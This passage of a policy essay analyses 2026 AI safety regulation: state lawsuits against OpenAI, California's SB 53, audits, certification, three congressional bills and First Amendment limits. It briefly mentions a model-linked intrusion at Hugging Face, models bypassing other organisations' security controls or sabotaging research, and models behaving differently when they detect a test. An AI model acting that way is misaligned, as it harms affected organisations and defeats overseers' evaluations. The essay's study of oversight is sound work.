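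California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) also describes allegations of deceptive safety claims. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the safety or rights of the community, such as factory pollution in a town's air. A state can prove one without identifying a false statement, so complete honesty about the tests would not necessarily have protected OpenAI.

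Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman over different dangers. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable when they knew it was dangerous. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide, helping mass shooters and collecting children's data without parental oversight. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance.

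The Florida Attorney General also objects to particular advertisements. According to the complaint, several of OpenAI's social media posts encourage people to trust ChatGPT for managing their healthcare but do not disclose that it can be wrong. The state wants to hold Altman personally liable because it says he directed or approved the deceptive conduct.

These cases differ from SB 53 claims in what a state has to prove and what it can win.

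| | SB 53 | Consumer-deception law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Catastrophic risk and the developer's own framework | What a company leads its customers to believe | Danger or interference that affects the public |
| Is a misleading statement necessary? | Yes for a false-statement claim, no for a broken framework or a missing report | Yes for a deception claim | No |
| Who can sue | California's Attorney General | A state's attorney general, and often consumers | A state, and sometimes others |
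| What the state can win | Up to $1 million per violation | In Florida, up to $10,000 per violation and an order to stop | An order to remove the danger |

SB 53 would not cover most of the harms in the Florida complaint, because they fall far short of the act's definition of catastrophic risk. Florida's maximum penalty per violation is smaller, but the total could be far larger because the state can sue over individual users. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a court found that OpenAI had misled 10,000 of them and counted each as a violation, the maximum penalty would total $100 million.

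Florida still has to show that particular statements were misleading. It quotes OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission", which the company could call puffery. Assurances to parents that teenagers can use ChatGPT safely are more specific, which makes them harder to dismiss. The suit may show whether states can punish vague claims about AI safety, but a ruling on advertisements to families would not settle what counts as a material falsehood in a technical report.

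California sued about four months after the Hugging Face intrusion, but has taken no known action over the February allegation about missing safeguards. As in the securities cases against Vale, Boeing and Massey, the authorities acted publicly after something had gone wrong. Prosecutors may give lower priority to a broken promise that has not yet hurt anybody, even though enforcing it could prevent an accident.

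### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company had opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the act.

OpenAI proposed that the law cover models during training and evaluation and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined such incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

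The definition fits the Hugging Face intrusion closely. It would not cover an incident in which a model sabotaged its own developer's research without touching another company, and perhaps not one in which a model damaged a hospital's computers without exposing confidential data. Arnold and Llerena's proposal would cover more because its test is whether an event reveals something new about the risk. But OpenAI's proposal goes further in another respect, because its duty to monitor models would regulate a developer's conduct directly, which SB 53 mostly does not do.

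Commentators disagreed about OpenAI's motives. Pranav Dixit of *Business Insider* suggested that the company could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and then take credit for slowing them down. Calvin found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", given its behavior at the time, but he welcomed the request. He thought it useful for legislators to hear from OpenAI that a model can be dangerous before release.

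In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, suggested a commercial motive for OpenAI's request. He argued that expensive requirements could protect established developers from smaller competitors, though he thought they might also be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2025, when it warned Governor Newsom that young companies could not absorb the cost of regulation as easily as large ones.

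This explanation is weaker than it first appears. Startups fall below the revenue threshold for most of SB 53's duties, so a new monitoring duty with the same threshold would affect OpenAI's large competitors but not startups. OpenAI said that its new security measures had already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would impose similar costs and delays on rivals that had not accepted them voluntarily. One Google DeepMind employee doubted that every rival would, and asked whether anyone thought xAI would ever slow down without being forced to.

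## How far the evidence carries over to AI, and the case for adding audits or approval

Disclosure rules seem to have made mines, water suppliers and oil and gas drillers safer, but those industries differ from AI in ways that probably helped the rules work. The table compares the older regimes with frontier AI on six conditions that affect whether disclosure changes safety practices. The marks are judgements based on evidence from each field.

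| Condition | Securities | Pollution and drinking water | Vehicles | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed measure of risk | Partly: accounting rules define profit and debt, but companies describe most risks in words | Mostly: anyone can count violations or tons of carbon, but pounds of different chemicals are hard to compare | Yes: crash-test scores and death rates | No: results depend on each developer's choice of tests and how hard it tries |
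| A standard the company did not write | Partly: for accounts, but not for how risky a business may be | Mostly: legal limits on water and discharges, but none in the Toxics Release Inventory itself | Yes: federal standards | No under the state laws; partly in the European Union |
| Independent measurement | Partly: outside auditors, whom the company pays | Partly: river samples and air monitors, but many figures come from the companies | Yes: NHTSA and IIHS test cars | Rarely: outsiders usually need the developer's invitation |
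| An audience with power | Yes: investors can sell or sue | Partly: regulators can act, but neighbours have little direct control | Yes: buyers can choose another car, and NHTSA can order recalls | Partly: customers and investors can leave, but most potential victims are neither |
| Frequent small harms to learn from | Yes: companies correct their accounts every year | Yes: violations and spills happen every year | Yes: crashes happen every day | Partly: there have been incidents, but no catastrophe |
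| Harm that money can compensate | Mostly: losses are financial, though investors recover little | Partly: money can pay for a clean-up but cannot reverse a fatal illness | Partly: insurers pay for repairs and treatment but cannot undo deaths | No, for the worst catastrophes the laws cover |

An agreed measure lets readers see whether a company has improved. If a town's water supplier breaks four limits one year and one the next, its customers and manager can see the change. Biology scores from two developers can't be compared this way, because developers test differently. Publishing test methods could help researchers agree on better ones, but somebody would still have to choose a common test, as NHTSA and IIHS did for cars.

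In most of the environmental studies, publicity reinforced a limit that the government had set. Even the crash-test ratings, which went beyond the legal minimum, used tests that outsiders wrote. Under California's law, by contrast, an AI developer chooses its own tests and limit. Independent testing would also be harder for AI than for water, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did.

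The White House is currently the most powerful audience for AI safety information. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Developers therefore have a strong reason to satisfy officials but little guidance on what to improve.

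Researchers can use frequent small harms to check whether a rule is working. If a road-safety rule cuts a region's deaths from 1,000 a year to 900, they can notice quickly, because chance alone typically moves the total by only about 30. If an AI rule halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of ten years without one rises only from about 90% to 95%, so researchers would learn almost nothing about the rule from a decade without a catastrophe. Reports of near misses could help, but California's reporting threshold excludes many of them.

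Older regimes also improved after failures such as the Upper Big Branch mine disaster and the Firestone crashes. Learning from failures is grim but tolerable when each one does limited harm. It is a poor plan for a catastrophe so large that the company responsible could not pay for the damage. Shavell's theory also favours regulation over liability in that case.

The size of the effects in older industries is therefore a poor guide to what to expect from AI. The evidence on false and selective reporting probably carries over better, because it depends on the gap between what a company knows and what others can check, and that gap is at least as wide in AI. Legislators could supply a common test, an outside standard, independent measurement and a more powerful audience for companies' disclosures. But because catastrophes are too rare to study statistically, legislators will have to decide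 without the kind of statistics that exist for cars.

### Disclosure as a first step

Supporters of SB 53 often defend it as a way to learn what a stricter law should contain. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own precautions and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later policy. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims.

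The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Cuéllar, one of that report's leaders, also worked on the Carnegie report and has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor now works for the California office that receives incident reports. The contributors know the law well, but several now have a stake in how it works.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can (*Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). For example, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes critics' concern that SB 1047's computing threshold would eventually catch routine models while missing smaller ones that more efficient training had made dangerous. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*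 (2026) describes the same difficulty in defining a frontier model.

SB 53 also has a fixed computing threshold, so disclosure laws can cover the wrong models too. If the threshold covers a harmless model, disclosure burdens the developer less than approval would, because the developer has to write a report instead of stopping a release. Missing a dangerous model is equally serious under either kind of law, since neither would apply to it.

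Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* stresses that yearly framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports create a continuous feedback loop. It also says the act's catastrophic-risk standard creates a duty of care that courts can evaluate. This overstates the act's effect, since a court could enforce only the precautions the developer had promised.

The learning argument has had some success. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* uses the term "reverse federalism" for a process in which states develop and refine common rules that Congress can then adopt. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, governments and companies have moved towards consensus on the broad outline of frontier AI rules but still disagree about definitions and scope.

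Much of the evidence that influenced the debate in 2026, however, did not come from mandatory reports. When ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders in September, they cited whistleblowers and incidents involving AI agents that summer. Hugging Face had discovered the best-known incident itself. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California must strengthen its evaluations and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Without these changes, the state could wait years for evidence that it does not collect under its current law.

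### The case that disclosure is too weak

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* objects that SB 53 makes companies explain what they do without making them prove that it works. The essay scores the act against four of the 37 principles in a framework for responsible AI. It gives 2 out of 5 each for governance, safety and accountability, and 1 for the handling of training data, an average of 1.75. It also criticises the act for leaving enforcement to one busy Attorney General, since injured people cannot sue under it.

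The score mostly reflects which principles the framework contains. A law about catastrophic risk will do badly on a test of how it handles training data, even if it prevents catastrophes. The objection about proof is stronger and does not depend on the score, because a developer can accurately describe an untested safeguard and still comply with the act.

The essay's historical evidence is weaker. Financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels did not end obesity, but a rule can reduce a problem without ending it, as the drinking-water reports did.

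ARI makes a more specific case in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. There, ARI identifies four things missing from the act:

- **Verification.** No one systematically checks whether developers keep their promises, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.
- **Standards.** A developer could lawfully publish a framework stating that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant.
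- **Updating.** California's legislature can amend the act fairly easily, but Congress might take years to change a similar federal law.
- **Emergency powers.** The act does not require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk, even one that it has found in a model already on sale.

Defenders can answer that no leading developer has published such an empty framework, because it would embarrass the company in front of customers, staff and legislators. That pressure can stop a developer from promising nothing, but it has not stopped several from weakening their promises to pause. Defenders could also reply that governments should not prescribe safeguards they cannot yet judge. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but not against emergency powers, which officials could use when the danger is already clear.

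ARI calls SB 53 a good first step, and the Carnegie report says more should follow it. They disagree less about the act than about what to add and how soon. Someone who expects AI to have catastrophic abilities within two years will think there is much less time to learn from disclosure than someone who expects them in twenty.

### Audits, and who chooses the auditor

The mildest addition to disclosure is an outside audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says advocates tried and failed to get this requirement into the two earlier laws.

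ARI's blueprint distinguishes between auditing compliance, which means checking whether a developer follows its framework, and auditing adequacy, which means checking whether the framework is good enough. If a framework promises a hacking test before each release, a compliance auditor would check that the test took place. An adequacy auditor would also ask whether one attempt per task was enough to reveal a dangerous ability. Illinois, like California, lets developers set their own risk thresholds, so its audits are likely to be more useful for checking compliance. As an interviewee told CIO Dive, safety audits work best when there is a standard or a defined set of expectations.

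A compliance audit would still help. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have examined OpenAI's evidence about the model's autonomy before release, whereas the Midas Project had only public documents. But a developer that expects an audit has more reason to write promises that are easy to keep.

The White House is seeking audits sooner, through voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire their own outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start without them. Earlier White House commitments offer limited reassurance, since Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what companies had promised.

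In Gujarat, auditors reported far more honestly once plants no longer chose or paid them and others rechecked their readings, so who appoints and pays auditors probably matters as much as whether audits are required. ARI's blueprint would adopt part of this design. Government examiners would do all the examinations at first, because ARI thinks no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. Later, each developer would face two examinations for each kind of risk, one by a verifier it chooses and one by a verifier the government assigns. The government would always do some examinations itself to check the private results.

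Audits also differ in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. Such work requires deep access to confidential information. An auditor who reads documents for two weeks might catch a missing test but would probably not catch falsified logs. If a law requires "an audit" without specifying its depth, a company could therefore comply with an audit that detects very little.

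### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposed that government-authorised private bodies certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. Ball later served on the Carnegie report's advisory group and now works at OpenAI.

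Experts could update the requirements faster than legislators could, and developers would have a financial reason to join. But the same reward would also tempt developers to choose lenient certifiers. Suppose certification saves a developer $40 million a year in expected claims. A strict certifier demands a $30 million safeguard, and a lenient one does not. The developer saves $40 million with either certificate, so choosing the lenient certifier leaves it $30 million better off. The government could withdraw a lenient certifier's authority, but it would first have to recheck the certifier's work.

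Protection from lawsuits also weakens a developer's incentive to take precautions that only the developer knows about. This is a reason for courts to treat certification as evidence of care rather than as a complete defence.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress is considering three stricter proposals, none of which is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Lori Trahan, an original cosponsor, now leads a revised version. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft that has been released in outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service, *Sen. Schiff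 Introduces Major AI Safety Package*, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the current versions of three bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER | SAFE AI | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
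| Power over release | The government can block a dangerous model | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release | A developer needs approval before every release of an advanced model |
| Other notable features | No binding federal safety standards | Tests before internal use; liability for unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | A full licensing system |

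FRONTIER stays closest to disclosure. According to King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, the original version would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier of its choice. Every six months, the verifier would tell the developer and the government whether the company's precautions were adequate. A smaller class of large developers would need only an auditor to certify that they followed their own frameworks.

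King expects verifiers to compete on quality, because no developer wants one that is slow or incompetent and because the Commerce Department could revoke a licence for biased work. But a developer may also want a lenient one, and Gujarat's auditors could lose their certificates too. A system of rechecks would make King's argument much stronger. He also points out that, because a company must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds, a laboratory that had spent $12 billion but sold nothing would escape both kinds of audit.

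SAFE AI would supply more of the missing conditions, including a standard not written by developers and measurements outside their control. It also covers models used only inside a company, which California's public reports miss. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could require developers to keep a specified level of human oversight over AI research. For example, CAISI could set a required level for the share of code changes that humans review, a figure that Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE AI the strongest of the three but criticise the 18-month wait before most of its measures would take effect.

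### Objections to approval, and the answers

MONITOR would turn disclosure without approval into an approval regime. Its supporters can argue that approval already exists informally, since the administration has been stopping releases, and that a statute would at least make the process public and consistent. The centre-left think tank Third Way argues in *Check Before Launch* that vetting must be mandatory, transparent and favourable to competition. A statute could also restrict the government. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would arguably have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

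Delay is the most obvious drawback of requiring approval. If a review takes three months and a developer finishes a better model every four, the public will mostly use models that are nearly a generation old. Patients, businesses and people defending computer networks would wait longer for improvements. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that traditional regulation is less effective against frontier development, which is global, than against domestic uses of AI. An American agency's review could delay American companies but not foreign competitors that sell elsewhere.

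Fixed deadlines and faster reviews for small updates would reduce the delay. But requiring approval only before *release* would still let the developer use the model internally during the three months of review, perhaps to build the next one. SAFE AI's tests before internal use address this risk, but they would delay research as well as release.

Critics also fear that large companies will capture the system and shape it to suit themselves. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026), a chapter on regulation in general, warns that compliance costs can act as a "protective moat" around established businesses. It cites George Stigler, the economist who also tested the effects of the Securities Act. A $50 million review would take 0.1% of annual revenue from a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 10% from one with revenue of $500 million. Exempting small developers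 would help, but it would also exempt a small developer with a dangerous model.

Officials can also favour friends or punish critics. Published criteria, written reasons and appeals to a court would limit this. Under ARI's blueprint, for example, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm. Similar safeguards could apply to an ordinary refusal. They would slow the government down, but developers would know what they had to prove, which they don't under the current practice.

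Missing tests are a harder problem, because nobody can yet measure catastrophic risk reliably. This weakens the case for approval but does not make approval useless. Suppose a regulator reviews 20 models, one of them dangerous, with a test that catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 20% of safe ones. On average, it would block 3.8 safe models and 0.6 dangerous ones. If each mistaken block costs $2 billion, the total cost is $7.6 billion, so the review is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model would cause more than about $13 billion in harm. Such a test may therefore be worth using to prevent a pandemic, but not to prevent $1 billion in property damage, the minimum under SB 53.

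The agency would also need staff who can run and interpret the tests. Third Way reports wide agreement that CAISI is understaffed and underfunded. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes letting private assurers take over some of the work once a healthy market develops. The government would have to approve these assurers and keep the authority to act if they fail. An agency with legal powers but few staff can end up doing thin reviews, as NHTSA did with consumer complaints.

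Even a well-staffed agency could give false assurance. Customers might take fewer precautions with a government-approved model, and a developer might stop looking for dangers once its model had passed. Regulators had approved both Volkswagen's cars and the Boeing 737 MAX. Continued monitoring after release and the power to withdraw approval would reduce this risk. A polished system card can also give readers false assurance, but government approval is likely to reassure them more.

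Opponents of licensing often prefer voluntary testing. According to a commentary in the Washington Examiner, CAISI already has agreements to test most frontier companies' models before launch, so the government can get an early warning without requiring a licence. These tests are valuable, and they take developers less time than getting a licence would. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement, and it would be most tempted to do so when it expected a bad result.

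### The constitutional limit on compelled speech

American courts may limit what any of these laws can make companies say, because the First Amendment protects a company's right not to speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a government can usually require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion or take a position on a disputed subject.

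A ruling on the Dodd-Frank Act shows where courts can limit required disclosure. Section 1502, which is next to the mine-safety section, required companies to investigate whether their products contained minerals that financed armed groups in central Africa. In 2015, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a challenge to one part, which made companies state that certain products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The court treated that label as a moral judgement that the government could not force a company to make about itself.

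Two rulings from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, are closer to AI. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it ruled against a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the risk. The court treated these assessments as compelled speech even though they were confidential.

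A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise makes it give opinions on a disputed subject, because experts disagree about whether AI poses a catastrophic risk. California could reply that the earlier laws concerned companies' views about other people's lawful speech, whereas SB 53 concerns physical dangers from a product. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a different California disclosure rule but said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings. California's argument seems stronger, though it fits test results better than a framework full of predictions and judgements. In December 2025, xAI sued California, partly on free-speech grounds, over another AI law's requirement to publish summaries of training data.

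The ban on false statements is safer, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. But it strongly protects debate about public policy, so if a chief executive told a journalist that fears of AI were exaggerated, a court might refuse to treat the remark as a commercial claim, even though SB 53's wording seems to cover it.

If courts narrowed the disclosure duties, the parts most likely to survive would be countable facts, such as which tests a developer ran, how many attempts the model had and how often it succeeded. Those facts are also the easiest to verify and compare. But readers would lose the developer's explanation of why it considered the results safe, which METR found useful to criticise. Legislators could respond by regulating conduct, for example by requiring a particular test or letting government examiners run it, which depends less on making a company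 speak.
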